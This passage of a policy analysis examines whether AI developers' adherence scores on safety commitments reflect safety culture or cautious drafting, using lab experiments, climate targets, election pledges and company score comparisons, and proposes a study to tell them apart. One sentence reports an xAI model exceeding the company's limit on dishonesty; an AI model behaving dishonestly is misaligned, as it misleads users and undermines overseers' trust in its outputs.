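Gallagher concludes that self-written rules will converge on the weakest ones. SaferAI also found weakening when it compared successive frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's removal of a numerical threshold. But The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases aren't a representative sample, and developers have also strengthened their commitments. xAI replaced placeholders with a measurable limit, and Anthropic promised to try to match its rivals' better safeguards. These cases also don't show that scoring caused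 the weakening. Anthropic blamed competition, which would exist without scores.

### A laboratory test of pledges and reviews

Experiments can separate the effect of a review from other pressures. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016), 195 German students played a game in groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, so individual players earned more by keeping their chips.

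The groups also faced a possible catastrophe that would cost each player €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer out of 100, and became steadily less likely with each chip above 50. Players first proposed a group target, then announced individual pledges, and finally contributed in two rounds. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding.

Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

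Reviews affected targets and pledges more than actual contributions. Groups that held a review before or after the contributions chose significantly higher targets than groups without one. Pledges were also higher with all three kinds of review, though the evidence for this was weaker. Contributions didn't clearly rise when the review came early or halfway through. They were 19% higher with a review at the end, which reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

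The timing determined whether a bold pledge helped a player's grade:

| When players graded each other | Effect of pledging 10 more chips |
|---|---|
| After the pledges | 3.3 grades better |
| Between the two rounds of contributions | No clear effect |
| After all contributions | 1.6 grades worse |

The last two rows compare players who had contributed the same amount. Those who had pledged less got better grades at the end of the game, which is the same bias against ambition that an adherence score has. Yet players who knew that a final review was coming didn't pledge less than players without one and, if anything, pledged more.

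That result suggests that reviewing conduct does not always make promises less ambitious. One likely reason is that pledges influenced other players. When others pledged more, players expected them to contribute more, and players who expected more also contributed more themselves. An AI developer may likewise make an ambitious promise in the hope that its rivals will do the same.

However, the players had less to fear from a bad grade than a developer has from a bad score, because the grades carried no penalty. They played only once apart from three practice games, so they had little chance to learn that modest pledges would earn better grades. They also had to pledge a number of chips, so they couldn't make their pledges vague. A company with lawyers and years of experience might respond quite differently.

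The experiment also supports the worry about modest promises. Players who pledged little almost always contributed little, while those who pledged a lot varied in how much they gave. Of the 39 groups, the 11 that contributed at least 75 chips had pledged 91 on average, while the six that contributed 50 or fewer had pledged about 75. Scoring players by whether they kept their pledges would have given high marks to many of those who contributed the least.

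### Bold promises made for show

Ratings of safety frameworks can instead push developers to promise more. SaferAI, for example, gives credit for promises in the text and deducts nothing if the developer later breaks them. In Weitzman's terms, the reward for a higher target (β) is positive and the penalty for falling short (γ) is zero. Whenever γ is smaller than β, a higher target earns more even if the developer misses it, so the best strategy is to promise as much as possible and deal with delivery later. The early review in the Barrett and Dannenberg experiment had a similar effect, because players could earn good grades for pledges they hadn't yet had to keep.

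So far, this pressure seems weak. Developers could score 54% in SaferAI's ratings by copying each other's best promises, yet the median score is only 18%. Fear of lawsuits, the cost of keeping promises and indifference to the ratings could all explain the gap.

Using an ambition rating together with an adherence score would balance the two pressures. The rating would reward each promise, and the adherence score would penalize each broken promise by more than that reward. A developer would then do best by promising what it expected to achieve.

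This works only if both measures cover the same document. SaferAI rated Anthropic's voluntary policy, but California can enforce only the compliance framework. A developer in that position can promise a lot in the policy, which earns it credit for ambition, and very little in the framework, the only document it can be fined under. A scorer can prevent this by rating the enforceable document separately and showing which promises appear only in the voluntary one.

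## Testing whether adherence reflects safety culture or cautious drafting

Two developers can have perfect adherence rates, one because its managers delay launches to keep safety promises, and the other because its lawyers wrote promises that no launch could break. The rates alone don't distinguish them, but researchers could check the different predictions that follow from each explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

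If cautious drafting produces high adherence rates, the rates should fall as commitments become more specific, since outsiders can then show more breaches. A developer's rate should rise when the developer drops a demanding commitment, even if its behavior stays the same. Adherence should also be unrelated to independent signs of safety culture, such as anonymous staff surveys or whistleblower reports.

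If safety culture produces high adherence rates, some developers should keep more promises than others even when the promises are identical, and those developers should also do better in staff surveys.

Suppose one developer keeps 95% of its own promises and another keeps 75%. A researcher then checks both against the same 20 commitments. If each has met 14, the original gap probably came from how cautiously they drafted their promises. If one has met 17 and the other 13, the gap is still 20 points and drafting can't explain it. Many real cases would probably fall in between, because a developer can have a strong safety culture and also draft its promises cautiously.

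One prediction of the culture explanation is that companies with the same commitments will score differently. The White House scores fit this prediction, with 16 companies ranging from 13% to 83% on identical commitments. But companies' scores can also differ for other reasons, including their business models and how much they publish.

The same scores show little sign that vague wording helps, since companies did about as well on the vaguest indicators as on the rest. This is a weak test, though, because no company could choose its own wording.

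The prediction about dropped commitments applies only to promises that the developer was breaking or about to break. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, for instance, would not have changed its adherence rate, because the commitment had apparently never come due.

### Eight companies with two scores

Published data allow one rough comparison between ambition and conduct. Eight companies have both an adherence score from Wang and colleagues and a stringency score from SaferAI, whose study first appeared as *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The adherence scores cover the shared White House commitments, while the stringency scores cover what each company promised in its own framework. These are the latest figures from both:

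| Company | Adherence to White House commitments | Rank | Stringency of own framework | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 1 | 33% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2 | 34% | 1 |
| Google | 76.7% | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 4 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 5.5 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 5.5 | 21% | 3 |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 7 | 16% | 7 |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 8 | 8% | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, then:

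correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 11.5) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.86

Earlier published figures give a correlation of about 0.77. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation as strong as 0.86 would occur less than 2% of the time. But with only eight companies, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

The companies that promised more in their frameworks also tended to do more of what all 16 had promised the White House. This counts against the idea that ambitious frameworks are mostly boasting. It also weakens the case for ranking developers by how well they keep their own promises, because the companies that did best on the shared commitments also tended to make the promises that were hardest to keep.

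The other eight White House signatories, none of which has a framework in SaferAI's study, fit the same pattern. They averaged 39% on the White House commitments, compared with 68% for the eight in the table. However, several, such as Adobe and Salesforce, do not mainly develop frontier models, so they had less reason to write a framework.

The correlation depends heavily on the companies at the top and bottom. Among the four in the middle (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), it is about zero. The data can separate OpenAI and Anthropic from Nvidia and Cohere, but they provide almost no evidence on whether Meta's fairly detailed framework goes with better conduct than Microsoft's.

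A third factor, such as how much a company discloses, could also drive both scores. Wang and colleagues gave points only for published evidence, and their search included safety frameworks. A company that describes its security in detail in its framework can therefore gain on both measures from the same paragraph. Company size is a less plausible explanation, since Nvidia and Amazon are much larger than Anthropic and score lower on both measures.

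Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is another possibility. Six of the eight companies belong to the forum, which publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. The correlation among these six is 0.66, which could easily be due to chance.

The adherence scores also use older evidence, up to the end of 2024, while SaferAI assessed the frameworks available in October 2025. Meta hadn't published its framework by the end of 2024.

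The comparison's main limitation is that every company in the table signed the same White House text, so none could raise its adherence score by promising less. To find out whether companies score higher when they draft their own promises cautiously, someone would have to score the eight companies on their own frameworks and compare the results with the rates in the table.

### Do companies miss harder climate targets more often?

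Many more companies have made climate promises than AI safety promises. In a report for The Conference Board, a business research group, Andrew Jones found that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many targets were at risk. Tonello (2026) summarised the findings in *Emission Impossible*. *Behind Schedule*, a study of corporate climate commitments, found that 72% of companies were behind the path they had committed to. Neither figure shows whether the harder targets are the ones companies are struggling to meet.

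*The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016) examined that question using companies' carbon targets. It found that companies with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them, whereas the confound would lead one to expect worse results on harder targets.

However, a company that completes a higher percentage of its target may still miss it. Suppose one company aims to cut its emissions by 40% and cuts them by 36%, while another aims for 5% and achieves 4%. The first has completed 90% of its target and the second 80%, but both would count as misses in an adherence score. If the second company had cut its emissions by 5%, it would have a perfect score, even though the first company's cut was about seven times as large.

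Companies also choose their own targets. A large emissions cut may look difficult to outsiders but be easy for a company that has already decided to close its coal plants. The result could therefore mean that hard targets motivate people, or that companies set hard targets when they already expect to do well.

Ioannou and his co-authors found a weaker effect where companies offered financial rewards. *Difficulty of Sustainability Performance Targets in CEO Bonus Plans* (Lenihan and Brennan, 2023) suggests one reason. It examines the sustainability targets that S&P 500 companies had tied to their chief executives' pay, and finds that companies set them below what they had already achieved. A chief executive could let performance slip and still hit such a target. The drafting explanation predicts this when someone's pay depends on the result.

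The kind of target may matter as well. *Managing Carbon Aspirations* (Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer, 2017) found that targets for absolute reductions were associated with significant cuts in emissions. An absolute target limits a company's total emissions, whereas a target per unit of output lets them grow with sales. The association doesn't show that the stricter targets caused the cuts.

Companies also revise many targets before anyone can judge whether they met them. Callery and Kim's *Evolving Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management* (2023) found that about half of active carbon targets changed before the target year. Emissions were higher on average after a change, especially one that reduced the cut the company had to make each year.

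Some of these changes look like improvements. In a later study, *Set & Done?*, Callery and Kim (2025) examined companies that increased the size of a target while pushing back its deadline. For instance, a company might replace a 20% cut over ten years with a 30% cut over twenty. The headline figure goes up, but the average cut falls from 2 percentage points a year to 1.5. In their summary in the Journal of Management Studies, *Do companies use long-term carbon targets to defer near-term action on emissions?*, they report that these companies had significantly larger increases in near-term emissions.

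Pressure from investors didn't always help. Companies were more likely to make this kind of change if they had many long-term institutional investors or faced shareholder resolutions on climate, and less likely if the media scrutinised their climate performance closely. The data cover 2010 to 2019, before the recent increase in companies openly retreating from climate promises.

AI developers could do the same by replacing a modest safeguard due this year with an impressive one due after several more model releases. This would raise a stringency rating that ignored deadlines, and it would also raise the adherence rate if the developer had been about to miss the original commitment.

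### What election pledges show

Political scientists have studied in far more detail whether parties keep their promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed et al., 2016) analysed 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. The final article (Thomson et al., 2017) covers over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns.

In the 2016 manuscript, parties that entered government at least partly kept 59% of their pledges (5,044 of 8,547). They did so for 89% of the 755 pledges to keep things as they were, but for only 56% of the pledges to change something. A party could therefore raise its rate a great deal by promising mostly to keep things as they are.

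This supports the confound, but we can't tell from these figures whether vagueness also raises the rate, because Thomson and colleagues counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could test whether the party had kept it. They excluded statements like "We support fair treatment for all", however firmly a party made them.

The 2017 Conservative manifesto in Britain suggests that the promises people care about can be harder to keep. Theresa May's government delivered 69% of its manifesto if every pledge counts equally, but 48% if pledges are weighted by how significant the public thought they were, PoliticsHome reported. It carried out four of the ten pledges that the public ranked highest. The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?* gives the examples of a promise to make maps of school buildings available to parents, which the government kept, and a promise to bring net migration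 below 100,000, which it broke.

Importance isn't the same as difficulty, and the result also depends on how people count pledges. A volunteer project that included more subjective statements found that the government had fulfilled 29% of its pledges, with another 55% in progress. The same government's record on the same manifesto could be 29%, 48%, 69% or, if work in progress counts as success, 84%.

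Thomson and colleagues also considered whether parties promise less when they expect obstacles. Parties in coalitions kept significantly fewer pledges than parties governing alone. If they had fully allowed for obstacles, they would have left out the pledges their partners might block and kept about as many. Small parties don't seem to write modest programmes just because they are unlikely to govern alone. In the US, the Republican Party regularly pledged a constitutional amendment banning abortion, although it would have needed unrealistically large majorities to pass one.

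The difference between coalitions and single-party governments suggests that adherence may also depend on the power to act, not just on culture or drafting. British governing parties kept 86% of their pledges, and every British government in the study had its own parliamentary majority. Their high rate may reflect that power more than honesty. An AI developer may likewise miss a commitment because it depends on someone else, such as a government institute that has to agree to test its models.

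The findings on climate targets and election pledges answer different questions, so both can be true even though they seem to conflict. The pledge studies suggest that governments keep their easier promises more often than their harder ones. The study by Ioannou and colleagues compares companies, and those that choose hard targets may be the ones most determined to cut emissions. AI developers could show both patterns at once. The most safety-minded developers would make the hardest promises and do more for safety than their rivals, but still break a larger share of their promises.

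### Is cautious drafting a good sign?

A developer that promises only what it can deliver may be behaving responsibly. An engineer who thinks a bridge could hold 30 tonnes might certify it for 20 because her calculations could be wrong and people will rely on the number. A developer that has never run a particular safety test has a similar reason not to promise it for every model, particularly if a regulator or a competitor will act on the promise.

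Bold promises also aren't always sincere. Thomson and colleagues point out that parties can have good reasons to make pledges they may not be able to keep, such as gaining room to negotiate or showing commitment to key supporters. A developer might do the same to please prospective employees or delay legislation.

But a developer that wants no constraints would write the same cautious text, because its lawyers would be guarding against liability rather than harm. *Behind Schedule* predicts that the next generation of corporate climate pledges will include force majeure clauses, which excuse a company if events outside its control stop it from delivering. A company could add such a clause because it is honest about uncertainty or because it wants an excuse, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

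The engineer's caution is reassuring because the bridge can hold more than 20 tonnes. For an AI developer, the equivalent is doing safety work it hasn't promised. If a developer promises 100 hours of outside testing and regularly commissions 150, its modest promise looks like a safety margin, but if it stops at 100 every time, the promise looks more like the most it is willing to do. To count as evidence, the extra work should require some sacrifice, because developers publish their models' capabilities for commercial reasons anyway.

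How a developer handles its breaches is also evidence of its safety culture. A developer that reports a missed test before anyone else notices accepts a lower adherence score so that others have accurate information. By contrast, when one of xAI's models exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, the company argued that the limit didn't apply. That may have been a fair reading of its policy, but it didn't show that xAI cared more about honesty than about its record. A developer with very vague promises may never have a clear breach to admit, so its silence is weak evidence that it has kept its promises.

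A developer's reasons for revising a commitment can also help show whether its adherence reflects safety culture or cautious drafting. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic keeps a changelog of revisions to its framework. This lets readers see when a commitment has been weakened, but they still have to judge the explanation. If a developer says it dropped a test because the results didn't predict real risks, it should be looking for a better one. The explanation is less convincing if the developer removes the requirement without replacing it.

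The two kinds of developer should also become easier to tell apart over time. A careful organisation can commit to a practice once it has followed the practice for a year or two and knows that it works, while one that wants to avoid constraints will keep finding reasons to wait.

None of these signs is conclusive, and a company could imitate some of them. But imitating all of them for several years would be expensive, and a company that did so would be doing much of the safety work anyway.

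### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could test whether adherence reflects safety culture or cautious drafting by comparing about a dozen developers against a common list of 20 commitments. Each commitment should describe a definite action, such as "had outside experts test the model before release". For every developer, the researchers would record whether it had promised each action and whether it had carried it out. They could then calculate the share of its own promises that each developer kept and the share of all 20 actions that it carried out. If drafting matters a lot, developers with modest promises should do much better on the first measure than on the second.

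Scorers shouldn't know which company the evidence concerns, because the company's reputation could influence them. One researcher could collect the documents and remove the names of companies and models before two or more other people score them. A distinctive policy or test result can still reveal the company, so the scorers should guess which company it is after each judgement. If they usually guess correctly, the researchers should report that and not describe the scoring as blind.

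The election study shows one way to give all scorers the same evidence. A specialist on each country gave six colleagues the evidence on a pledge without revealing their own verdict, and all seven then classified the pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. Across 40 pledges, pairs of researchers agreed 93% of the time on average. The two White House scorers agreed on 75.6% of their judgements, but each had to supply their own source and quotation, so they may sometimes have relied on different evidence.

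Revisions to safety frameworks allow a before-and-after comparison. The researchers would score a developer's conduct for perhaps six months on either side of a revision, and apply the old policy to both periods. An invented example shows how this separates conduct from drafting:

| Conduct scored | Policy applied | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | Old | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| After the revision | Old | 15 of 20 (75%) |
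| After the revision | New | 15 of 16 (94%) |

The developer's published rate would rise from 70% to 94%. Of that 24-point increase, 5 points would come from better conduct and 19 from dropping four promises the developer wasn't keeping. Developers that didn't revise their policies should serve as a comparison group, since a new law or a frightening incident could change every developer's conduct at the same time.

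The hardest part would be finding an independent measure of culture. Stelling and colleagues included three criteria on culture, covering the tone set by leaders, the company's attitude to risk and whether staff can speak up. In the first version of their results, xAI averaged 58% on these criteria, second only to Anthropic's 63%, while OpenAI got 15%. Across the eight companies with White House scores, the correlation between these culture scores and adherence is only about 0.26. This is weak evidence that adherence has little to do with culture, because the scores reflect what companies wrote about their culture in their frameworks and so are another measure of drafting.

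An anonymous staff survey run by an outside organisation would be a better test. It could ask about events instead of attitudes, for example "In the past six months, did your team shorten a safety test to meet a deadline?" or "Has anyone in your team delayed a release over a safety concern?" The researchers should run the survey before publishing any adherence scores, so that the scores don't influence the answers.

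Whistleblower reports are harder to interpret, because a company with no reports may have few problems or may have staff who are too frightened to complain. The aftermath of each report would be more informative, including whether the company investigated and whether the person who complained still works there.

Developers would have to allow such a survey, and those with the worst cultures would be most likely to refuse. The researchers could contact current and former employees directly, but people with grievances might be more likely to reply. Regulators or large customers could make participation a condition of doing business, which would reduce both problems.

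A dozen developers would also be too few to reliably detect anything but a strong relationship. The study would have at least an 80% chance of finding a link between the survey results and adherence only if the true correlation were about 0.73 or higher, so a result close to zero would not rule out a moderate link.

The before-and-after comparison is less affected by this problem, because it compares each developer with itself and can include several revisions. Researchers could start it now, since it needs only old and new versions of the policies and public evidence of what developers did. The survey could follow once enough companies agreed to take part.
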